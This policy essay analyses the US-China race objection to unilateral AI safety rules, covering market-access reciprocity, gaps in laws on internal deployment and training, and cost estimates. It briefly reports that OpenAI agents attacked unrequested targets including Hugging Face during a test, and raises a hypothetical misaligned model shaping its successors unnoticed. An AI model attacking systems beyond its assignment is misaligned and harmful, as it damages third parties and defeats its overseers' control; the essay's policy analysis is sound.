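# Where the race objection to unilateral AI safety rules retains force

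## What the race objection claims and how market access answers it

The race objection, also called the unilateral-handicap objection, is an argument against AI safety rules that one country adopts alone. It holds that such a rule slows the country's own AI developers while a less restrained rival carries on and ends up in the lead. In practice the country is nearly always the United States and the rival is China, since companies in those two countries build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

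American politicians were using the race objection well before 2026. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a critique by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects examples. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Vice President JD Vance feared that if America paused for safety, it might become dependent on Chinese AI. The worry is bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere else.

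In September 2026 the objection became the main political reply to a proposal from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow capability gains enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He called this pacing, and wanted to do it without giving up the American lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei himself granted the objection some force. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do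 if China chose not to slow down as well, a remark that Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relayed from Reuters in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Four men in or near the administration and the Republican leadership answered him, and they did not all make the same point.

On 13 September, President Donald Trump conceded that AI needs some regulation but offered no specifics, and said he did not want to cede the edge to China (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", that the government already has "tremendous" power over the companies, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). By 25 September he was calling to leave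 AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. After dinner with Amodei two days later, Trump still argued that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*).

House Speaker Mike Johnson objected to government compulsion of AI companies, and most of all to a halt in development. In a CNN interview covered by Murphy (2026) in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, he predicted that China "will overlap us" if the government starts regulating AI development. In remarks reported the same day by Phifer (2026) in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, he said Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". Two days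 later, Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported that he had told journalists the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, that companies "can self-regulate", and that they should slow down if they want to. He also said that AI needs independent auditors and transparency from developers. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and Johnson was evidently willing to accept some rules less burdensome than one.

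Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mostly talked about liability. On 15 September he told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported that Bessent refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for the labs, which he said "can slow down any time they want to". Bessent does hold a strong form of the race view, but he had stated it before Amodei's essay came out. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported it in June, and early in September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*).

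David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, made the narrowest point of the four. According to Scribner, he replied that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, can control AI's pace without a regulatory framework.

### The four premises

Behind the slogans is an argument that someone can check step by step. Against any given rule, it needs four premises:

1. The rule slows those it binds.
2. The rival does not bear it.
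3. The lost time changes who leads.
4. Who leads matters more than the risk the rule removes.

The first three premises can be stated as arithmetic. Let the lead, L, be the number of months the rival needs to reach the leader's present level of capability. Let d be the number of months the rule delays the leader, and r the number it delays the rival. After these delays, the lead is L − d + r. Premise 1 is that d is greater than zero. Premise 2 is that r is zero, or at least much smaller than d. Premise 3 is that d − r is greater than L, so the lead becomes negative and the rival is ahead.

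The race objection fails without its first premise, that the rule slows the company it binds. A law that makes a company publish the results of tests it has already run takes hardly any of the company's time, so a rival that escapes the duty gains hardly any. The objection also fails without its second premise, that the rule slows only one side. If a hypothetical leader is six months ahead and a rule delays both sides by four months, the lead is still six months. If the rule delays only the leader, the lead shrinks to two months, but the leader stays ahead, so the third premise, that the rule changes who leads, is false. The order changes only when the one-sided delay exceeds six months.

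A defender of the objection may fairly reply that a shorter lead is bad even if the order stays the same, because a country two months ahead has less room for error than one six months ahead. But this changes the argument, since under premise 4 each month of lead must then have high value, not just first place.

Premise 4 is a value judgement, and the objection needs it because coming second might otherwise be the lesser evil. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated it bluntly in a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Bessent's "nothing else would matter" goes further. If losing the lead made everything else worthless, no danger, however large, could justify a rule that put the lead at risk. Most people who use the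 objection presumably don't mean this. Pringle cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade "low" but put it as high as 10%. Anyone who takes such a figure seriously has to weigh the harm of losing the lead against the part of the risk that the rule would remove, which may be much smaller than the whole.

Refuting any one of the premises defeats the objection, but it doesn't show that the rule is good, because a rule can be useless even if it doesn't reduce the lead at all.

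Johnson, Bessent and Sacks all told the companies that they were free to slow down by themselves, but this advice conflates two races. In the race between companies, which includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, any company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. A national rule fixes that problem because it binds all of them at once. Amodei asks for such a rule in one of his proposals. Anthropic has committed to letting in outside evaluators, and he wants governments to require the same of its competitors.

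In the race between countries, America's place depends on its fastest developer. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI does not, the national lead hardly moves. But if every American lab followed the advice to slow down, the country would lose the same number of months as it would under a law that required the same slowdown. Anyone who thinks a compulsory slowdown would hand China the lead should think the same of a voluntary one that every lab joined. The advice is harmless to the national lead only if few companies follow it, and then it does little for safety. Companies could drop a voluntary slowdown the day a rival drew level, while Congress repeals laws slowly, but Congress could write such an exit into the law.

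### How market access makes a rule reciprocal

Premise 2 is the premise lawmakers can most directly make false. To do so, they need reciprocity, which means the rival must face the same rule or one of similar cost. The usual way to get this without the rival government's consent is a market-access rule, which anyone, foreign or domestic, must meet to sell in a country.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 works like this. It covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. Take two companies that build them, Mistral in Paris and Moonshot AI in Beijing, and suppose that both offer a model to European customers. The Act applies to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Both companies therefore have to do the following:

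- keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model;
- give information to businesses that build products on it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The provider of a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk must also test it for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of free and open-source models below that level have lighter duties, again regardless of nationality. Moonshot may even have one more duty than Mistral, because a provider from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it.

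These duties take Mistral some time and money, so premise 1 of the race objection may well hold. But Moonshot must do the same work to sell the same kind of model to the same customers, so premise 2 is false for those sales. If Moonshot refuses, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the model off the market. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by following lower standards elsewhere.

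Under that last provision, a company that sells in Europe has to answer for its copying and training even if both happened entirely in Beijing. Extraterritorial rules go further and claim to bind conduct outside a country's borders even without a sale there. The AI Act does this in part, since it covers some foreign companies whose AI systems are not on sale in the EU but whose output people use there. A legislature can write an extraterritorial rule about anything, but the rule creates reciprocity in practice only if the country can make foreign companies obey. To do that, it must be able to withhold something they want, such as customers or supplies, or seize something within its reach, such as local assets. American export controls use supplies in this way, and they extend to some chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

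China also sets conditions on entry to its market. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion. The rules have different purposes from Europe's, and a prominent one is control of political content. But reciprocity requires only a similar burden, and a Chinese developer with a public chatbot does bear some regulatory burden at home. In this part of the business, then, an American company bound by rules is not racing a Chinese company bound by none.

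The United States could use the same method. Suppose Congress adopted Johnson's idea of independent auditors and required an audit of every frontier model sold in America. A Chinese developer with American customers would need the audit just as OpenAI would, so Johnson's worry about China would lose most of its force against that rule, at least in the American market.

The race objection would keep some of its force. A foreign company can stay out of a market it considers not worth the trouble, which a domestic company can rarely do. A Chinese developer that sells only in China has no obligations to an American auditor. Several of the strongest Chinese models also earn little abroad, which leaves regulators little revenue to threaten. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis which found that two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the best American models while remaining free to download. The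 AI Act counts free distribution as supply to the market when it is part of a commercial activity, so the legal duty still applies. But users download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and an order to withdraw a model does not delete the copies they already have. Market access therefore answers the race objection well for ordinary commercial sales, but less well for free downloads than the text of the law suggests.

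### Where there is no sale

All of this depends on a foreign company selling, or at least supplying, to the regulator's market. The regulator can set terms because the company wants access that the regulator can refuse, so this leverage disappears when the company doesn't want access. Three kinds of AI activity fall outside the method for that reason, and they include much of what worries people most.

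Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Staff may use a new model to write code, design and run experiments, or produce training data for the next model. A company could do this for months with a system far better than anything it sells. The acceleration that alarmed Amodei comes largely from internal deployment, since AI carries out recursive self-improvement within the labs. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's database were also deployed internally. Pringle notes that they were undergoing a test at the time, not working for a customer.

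Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusting the model's weights until it performs well. A market-access rule can attach conditions to the training of a model that its developer later sells, as Europe's copyright duty does. If the developer never sells the model abroad, the condition never applies, but the capability still exists. A country that limits training at home therefore can't count on its market to impose the same limit on a rival. How far existing law falls short on training and internal deployment is a separate question.

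Military use means the use of AI by armed forces and intelligence services to pick targets, sift intelligence, plan operations, attack computer networks and steer weapons. Arbel and Tokson point to the war in Ukraine, where both sides have drones that can identify and destroy a target without a human's explicit permission. Contractors often sell such systems, but to their own governments, and the rival country has no say in the sale. The People's Liberation Army does not need a licence from Washington or Brussels to use a Chinese model. The AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so even Europe's armed forces and their suppliers do not have to meet its terms for such systems.

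## Why rules on internal deployment and training are the hardest to make reciprocal

Amodei wants safety rules, but he is also one of the most careful defenders of the race objection. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he discussed American bills to measure, and perhaps one day restrict, the dangers of AI in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Opponents of the bills had argued that if America slowed itself down, "China will just jump ahead and beat us". Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct".

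He said that if the two countries are level, it is rational for each to keep advancing the technology, because it has so much economic and military value. He also did not trust authoritarian governments to use powerful AI well, and he saw no way to bind both sides. One law can cover every American developer, but between America and China he saw only "Hobbesian international anarchy", meaning that no authority can hold the two governments to a promise.

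Amodei wanted America to build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. A country two years ahead could take six months to make its models safe and still be in front. Export controls on chips would help create that lead by slowing the rival without forcing America to hurry. He granted that the plan might be futile. He expected little from diplomacy unless someone produced compelling evidence of danger to both countries, and he told people who wanted a pause that finding such evidence should be their first task.

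His position has since moved. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes a June 2026 essay in which he endorsed binding tests before release, with government power to block an unsafe model. In September he called for pacing. But a test before release does not cover the preceding weeks or months in which staff already use the model to build the next one, so the 2025 concession still needs an answer for that period.

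### What goes wrong inside the lab

Suppose a lab in San Francisco and a lab in Hangzhou have each trained a model far better than anything they sell, and each wants to use its new model immediately to help design a successor. Congress then passes a law forbidding such use until outside evaluators have tested the model, which no federal law requires today.

Under a US rule on internal deployment or training, a San Francisco lab has to wait while a Hangzhou lab carries on. The Hangzhou lab doesn't have to evade the law, because it never wanted to do anything in America with that model, so Congress has no sale to block. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the weakness to product law. Lawmakers adopted that law's assumptions that a company develops a product before selling it, that the danger comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin when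 the product enters the market.

Congress could threaten the Hangzhou lab's other business instead. One enforcement option Kwon and Casper list is to restrict a company's outside sales until it shows that its internal use complies. That might work on a foreign company with many American customers. But a second difficulty is that somebody would have to check what the lab was doing in Hangzhou.

Outsiders can learn about a released model from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis. For a model used only inside the company, they depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Testing the company's public products doesn't fill this gap, because labs often run different versions in-house. Kwon and Casper give the example of "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An in-house system may also be able to read private code, launch training runs or direct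 other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

A government can deal with part of this at home through subpoenas, inspectors and whistleblower protections. America's nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data, and Congress could try something similar at AI labs. But neither the US nor China can post inspectors at the other's labs, so a promise by either government to restrain its own labs would rest largely on trust.

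The third difficulty is that delays to internal deployment compound. Releasing a product three months late loses a company three months of sales, but if its own researchers get a model three months late, their work slows and the next model arrives later too. That model's help with the one after it is then also delayed. Kwon and Casper write that the first company to reach transformative capabilities internally gains "compounding advantages" in research productivity. They describe internal deployment as upstream of everything a company later sells.

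AI developers had said for some time that their models do such work. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei saying in 2025 that Claude, Anthropic's model, was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". They also cite his estimate that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Altman had set OpenAI the goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028.

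A single three-month pause pushes back a lab's whole schedule by about three months, or perhaps less if staff do useful work with older models in the meantime. If progress is speeding up, a three-month lag will mean a larger gap in model capability next year than it does now, even though the lag itself doesn't grow.

A rule that applies to every new model slows a lab more than a one-off test does. One example is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a lab may not use a new model to make later models more capable. The lab waits once for each generation, so the delays add up. If AI also shortens the time between generations, waiting takes up a growing share of the schedule, while a rival without the rule gets the full benefit of the faster pace. The compounding argument is therefore much stronger against repeated waiting periods than against a one-off test, and it has no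 force against a duty that a lab can meet while it keeps working.

### How far American rules reach into American labs

No American law comes close to the hypothetical one above. Kwon and Casper examined the rules that lawmakers in the United States and the European Union had passed or proposed by January 2026, and found three gaps in how those rules treat internal deployment.

The first reason is unclear scope. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying noncompliant systems doesn't cover a system kept in-house, however capable.

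Another gap arises when companies assess a constantly changing system only at fixed times. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January. Every day in February, engineers train it further, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March it may have quite different abilities, but the company has no duty to disclose them if, by its own criteria, it treated each change as too small to matter. Products change in steps because customers want stable versions, but a tool that only its maker uses doesn't have to.

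Regulators also lack information about models that companies keep in-house. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which guides providers of general-purpose models in complying with the AI Act, a company files a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it places the model on the market. For an in-house model, officials mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety processes and hear about serious incidents after they happen. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give American officials much stronger powers to demand material, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

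California has gone furthest among the laws now in force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text that AGORA (2025), in *California SB 53 September 2025*, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces, "deploy" means to make a model available to a third party. The public report that must accompany a new model is therefore due only on release. For internal use there are separate duties, and a large developer must do the following:

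- publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- describe in that framework how it reviews those risks when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally";
- describe how it protects unreleased weights;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer itself specifies.

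The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. It does not define "extensively", so a company has to decide for itself when experiments with a new model become extensive use. Officials receive summaries without the test data needed to check them.

Amendments made before SB 53 passed took risk assessments of internally used models out of public disclosure, leaving only the confidential summaries, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law does not let officials order a company to stop using a model because a summary looks alarming. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but lists recursive self-improvement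 among the problems that California still has to deal with.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York is a little stricter in places. A developer that wants a different schedule for its summaries needs the state's agreement, and it must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows. Large developers must also file a statement with the state giving their owners, addresses and contacts. Officials can learn from these statements which companies to watch, but not what models those companies run.

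The duties in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", which weakens reciprocity. Suppose that the Hangzhou lab is large enough to qualify and sells an older frontier model to customers in Manhattan. The Act would cover that model, including the lab's internal use of it, but it would not cover the newer, stronger model that the lab trained in China and runs only there.

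SB 53 has no clause of this kind, and it defines a frontier developer by what a company has trained, regardless of where, so a Chinese lab could qualify. But California would need some way to enforce a fine, and a lab with no customers, staff or assets in America would have little reason to pay it.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers should have controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The controls apply "during training and deployment", and companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other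 systems. The summary does not distinguish between internal and external deployment, but monitoring during training at least begins before there is anything to release. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with standards for the controls and board reviews to follow in January.

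The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that all six signatories are American, so no Chinese lab has taken on the same commitments through it. The administration has therefore secured a one-sided commitment despite objecting to one-sided rules. If the companies keep it, it slows America as much as a law requiring the same things would.

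### Europe and China both leave in-house work largely alone

The EU's AI Act treats Mistral and Moonshot alike when they sell to Europeans, but not when each uses a model only in-house.

The Act treats AI systems and the models inside them separately. It covers systems that a company puts into service, including for its "own use" in the Union. Kwon and Casper take this to mean that internal deployment in the EU triggers the Act. They draw on a legal commentary, Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which gives arguments for and against covering in-house work. Even if the Act does cover it, the heavy duties for systems apply mostly to listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI research isn't on the list.

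The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the model being placed on the market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Kwon and Casper argue that the duties can still cover internal models, because the Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most in-house models that do real work are part of a larger system with tools and access to data, so they would count as placed on the market.

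But the same passage of the preamble exempts a model used only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Nobody has settled whether a model that writes most of the code for the next product is essential to providing that product. It would be odd to say that it isn't, and harder each year as AI does more of the work, but a company's lawyers could argue it either way.

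The Act also has two exclusions for research. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this includes, for example, a model that safety researchers build to study bad behaviour, but not one that speeds up commercial development. The second covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. A lab can therefore train a model and experiment on it under this exclusion, but the exclusion no longer applies once the model starts doing regular work. In practice, a model may move from experiments to daily use so gradually that no one can say when the change happened.

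European rules on training are partly reciprocal, because some of them also apply to models that are trained elsewhere and go on sale in the EU. Developers of these models have duties on copyright, documentation and training data. Those that sign the Code of Practice also commit to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before the model goes on the market. A Chinese developer that signed the Code and planned to sell in Europe would therefore have to start this work in China long before it had a European customer.

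The developer can avoid most of this by choosing what to sell. It could keep its strongest model at home and export a smaller one trained on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The duties would then apply to the smaller model. The rule on own use covers only use in the Union, so it excludes Moonshot's engineers in Beijing but may include Mistral's in Paris. Pistillo also considers a clause that covers AI systems abroad when people use their output in the EU. A lawyer could perhaps argue that a model on sale in Paris is the output of the Beijing system that helped to build it, but this argument is rather strained and still depends on a sale in the EU.

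China's rules have the same limit, and it is more explicit. Article 2 of the 2023 generative AI measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Providers that do offer it to the public must follow some rules on training, such as using lawfully obtained data. But a lab that keeps a model in-house has no duty under the measures to submit it for a security assessment, whatever the model can do.

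Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute the common American view that China doesn't regulate AI, and they have a good case for public-facing services. By the end of 2025, developers had filed more than 700 generative AI models with the Chinese authorities. They conclude that if Americans were waiting for China to reciprocate before being cautious, "the reciprocity had already been there". This is largely right for chatbots but wrong for the Hangzhou lab's unreleased model, because the review they describe is required only before a service launches to the public.

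Another of their examples does bear on training. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying them to build demand for domestic chips, even though the H200 was better than the Chinese chips available. By choosing to handicap Chinese training, Beijing showed that it can slow its own labs when it has a reason to, and that their in-house work isn't free of every burden. But the reason was industrial policy, and Beijing could drop the restriction at any time, whatever rules America keeps.

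### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most duties begin with a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose attaching them to the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Once a company passes the threshold, the regulator could look at how it trains, tests, stores and uses its models as a whole.

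Ball and Ramakrishnan think that AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. American regulators can approve a pill because the process for making it hardly changes from year to year. They supervise a bank as a whole because its products can become dangerous overnight as a result of something the bank does elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that thresholds based on the computing power used in training were already missing important models. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and code.

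The approach has clear advantages for internal deployment. A company spends the billion dollars whether or not it ever sells the result, so the duties already apply during training. The regulator doesn't have to decide when a changed model has become a new one, which partly closes the gap that Kwon and Casper illustrate with their system in January and March. A covered company could report at regular intervals what new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. The regulator could also look beyond models, for example at how the company guards its research secrets or screens its staff. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts have long experience with that tactic, and so few companies work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious.

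None of this makes the rule enforceable abroad. Congress could write the threshold to cover any company in the world, and a large Chinese developer might well exceed it. But the regulator would need the developer's accounts to confirm that it was covered, and access to its offices, computers and staff to check whether it complied. American bank supervisors have this access because the banks are in America. The Federal Reserve can turn away a foreign bank whose home government doesn't supervise it properly, and Congress could imitate that for AI by admitting a foreign developer to the American market only if a credible supervisor oversaw the whole company. This would extend supervision to some internal work, but only at companies that badly wanted American customers, and only if Beijing let the supervisors in or ran a supervisory system that Washington trusted.

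Washington can act quickly inside American labs. On 12 June 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Up to 70% of the technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, and although some have become citizens, such a ban can lock many of a lab's own engineers out of its best models. The department later reversed the order. But it had no equivalent power over Z.ai, a Chinese lab that released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order.

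A rule that covers internal work better can be harder to make reciprocal. Product rules miss much of what happens inside labs in both countries, while entity-based regulation would cover that work in America but not in China. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that some kinds of regulation might erode an American lead and others might protect it. They are unsure which kinds would do which, and say they may lean towards different answers.

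### One premise out of four

The difficulty of binding a Chinese lab strongly supports premise 2, that the rule does not bind the rival, but it doesn't establish the three other premises the objection needs.

The difficulty of making a rule reciprocal does not show that the rule slows anyone down, which is premise 1 of the race objection. A developer can keep using its models while it writes the summaries SB 53 requires, but a waiting period stops its researchers from using the model.

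Premise 3 is that the lost time changes who leads. In his 2025 plan, Amodei assumed the opposite. He accepted that a slowdown would shrink the lead but still wanted one, because a country that gives up six months of a two-year lead is still ahead. Whether America has a large enough lead is a question of fact, and the secrecy of in-house work makes it hard for the objection's defenders to answer too. If outsiders can't see what a Chinese lab is running internally, they can't be sure that a given delay would put it in front. The American lead may be smaller or larger than public models suggest.

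Premise 4 holds that leading matters more than the risk the rule removes. The compounding argument supports both sides of that comparison. When AI speeds up research, each month of lead is more valuable because a lab makes more progress in it, but mistakes inside the lab are also more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a misaligned model that its developer uses to create new models, update old ones and monitor the company's security. The faster such a model works, the more successors it will have shaped before anyone notices the misalignment.

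## The reply that safety rules cost too little to matter

The race objection's first premise is that a rule slows those it binds. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this with arithmetic in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He accepts that there is a race and wants America to win it, but he thinks the safety rules under discussion in 2025 were too cheap to affect the result. He means SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill that Dean Ball proposed, all of which deal mainly with disclosure, testing and reporting.

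### From $25 million to a 9.8-fold advantage

Alexander starts with the cost of testing. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already test publicly available models for dangerous abilities, and he guesses that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo $15 million. Companies pay better than nonprofits, so he allows $25 million for a lab doing the same work. He then guesses that OpenAI's GPT-6 will cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. Even at the low end, testing would add only 0.1% to the cost of training.

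People who worked at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of the training cost. He expected safety advocates to ask next for outside audits and for chips that report their location. He estimated that these would add "maybe another 1%", but admitted he didn't know the details.

The last step is to calculate how much the added cost would reduce America's lead. He estimates that America has ten times as much computing power for AI as China. If American training runs cost 2% more, the same budget buys slightly smaller runs, so a model that would have been ten times the size of China's best would instead be about 9.8 times the size (10 ÷ 1.02).

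The arithmetic is correct, but most of the inputs are guesses. Alexander estimated the nonprofits' budgets, the price of GPT-6 and the second 1% himself, and the first 1% is a guess by unnamed lab employees. None of these figures is a measurement of what a lab has spent to comply with a law.

His figures allow a rough conversion into time. He says a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If each doubling of compute produces the same amount of progress, a 2% cost uses up log 1.02 ÷ log 10 of that lead, which is a little under 1%, or three to six days. He allows that his first 1% might really be 10%, in which case the loss is two to four weeks. He also allows that there might be ten such burdens, which together could tip a close race. Ten burdens of 10% each would double the cost of a run and halve the American advantage, a loss of roughly four to seven months.

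Earlier versions of the argument used much smaller sums. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, priced a good set of tests at about $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million that Google's Gemini was thought to have cost to train. Alexander's testing bill is about a hundred times larger and his training bill at least 130 times larger, so the ratio is almost the same. A month before Wilson's paper, his employer, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, had published a ceiling of 0.5% in *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024). Both estimates cover only tests before release, and neither includes the cost of delay.

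### The comparison with chip exports

Alexander then finds that China's access to Nvidia's advanced chips could change the American lead far more than safety rules would. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at the usual rate. If Washington let Nvidia sell the chips to China directly, as the administration kept proposing, the ratio could fall as low as 1.7.

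Alexander calls the fall from about 30 to 1.7 "orders of magnitude worse than any safety regulation". Yet many people who warn that safety rules will lose the race ignore chip exports or support them. His main example is David Sacks, who opposed safety rules while working to loosen chip controls. Alexander also disputes the claim that export controls backfire by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. If that were true, he says, America should want safety rules a hundred times stricter, since they would make its own engineers more efficient too.

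The comparison is a little unfair, but correcting it does not bring the two effects close in size. The 30-fold and 1.7-fold figures describe compute added in a single year, while the tenfold advantage that safety rules would trim to 9.8 describes each country's total compute. Chips were also already being smuggled, so the realistic starting point was nearer ten than 30. And the projected collapse happens only if China buys the chips, and Beijing has already discouraged its labs from buying the H200.

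The comparison with chip sales exposes an inconsistency in anyone who favours those sales but calls a reporting duty a gift to China. It has no force against someone who opposes both. Amodei, for example, wanted strict chip controls in 2025 and still took the race objection seriously. Even if chip sales help China much more than a safety rule does, the rule's smaller effect can still matter.

### Krishnan's answer

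In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), fellow blogger Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion because he thinks Alexander measured the wrong thing. The 1–2% figure holds only if a lab can hire some evaluators and otherwise carry on as before, and Krishnan says no organisation works like that. New checks require more coordination, so the whole lab tries fewer ideas in a year.

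His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. The lawyers are 2.5% of the staff and probably don't account for much more than 2.5% of the company's costs, but he thinks they slow the business by far more than that. He grants that they may prevent enough harm to be worth it. He also wonders whether the 22-year-old prodigies labs compete for would want to work under more compliance requirements.

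Krishnan is right that time matters more than fees. A rich lab can buy more chips, but it can't recover a lost month. If paperwork and approvals slowed its research by 5%, it would lose about 18 days every year, and after three years it would be nearly two months behind where it would have been. On these assumptions, Alexander's estimate of three to six days would be far too low.

But Krishnan doesn't show that disclosure rules have any such effect. His summary of the 1–2% figure leaves out the tenfold markup, which may be too small but was included to cover complexity, staff and delay. The Facebook example gives the size of a department but doesn't measure the strain it causes, and a company with billions of users needs lawyers for many things besides safety. As for the prodigies, a commenter who knows many leading AI researchers replied that nearly all of them want the technology built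 with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

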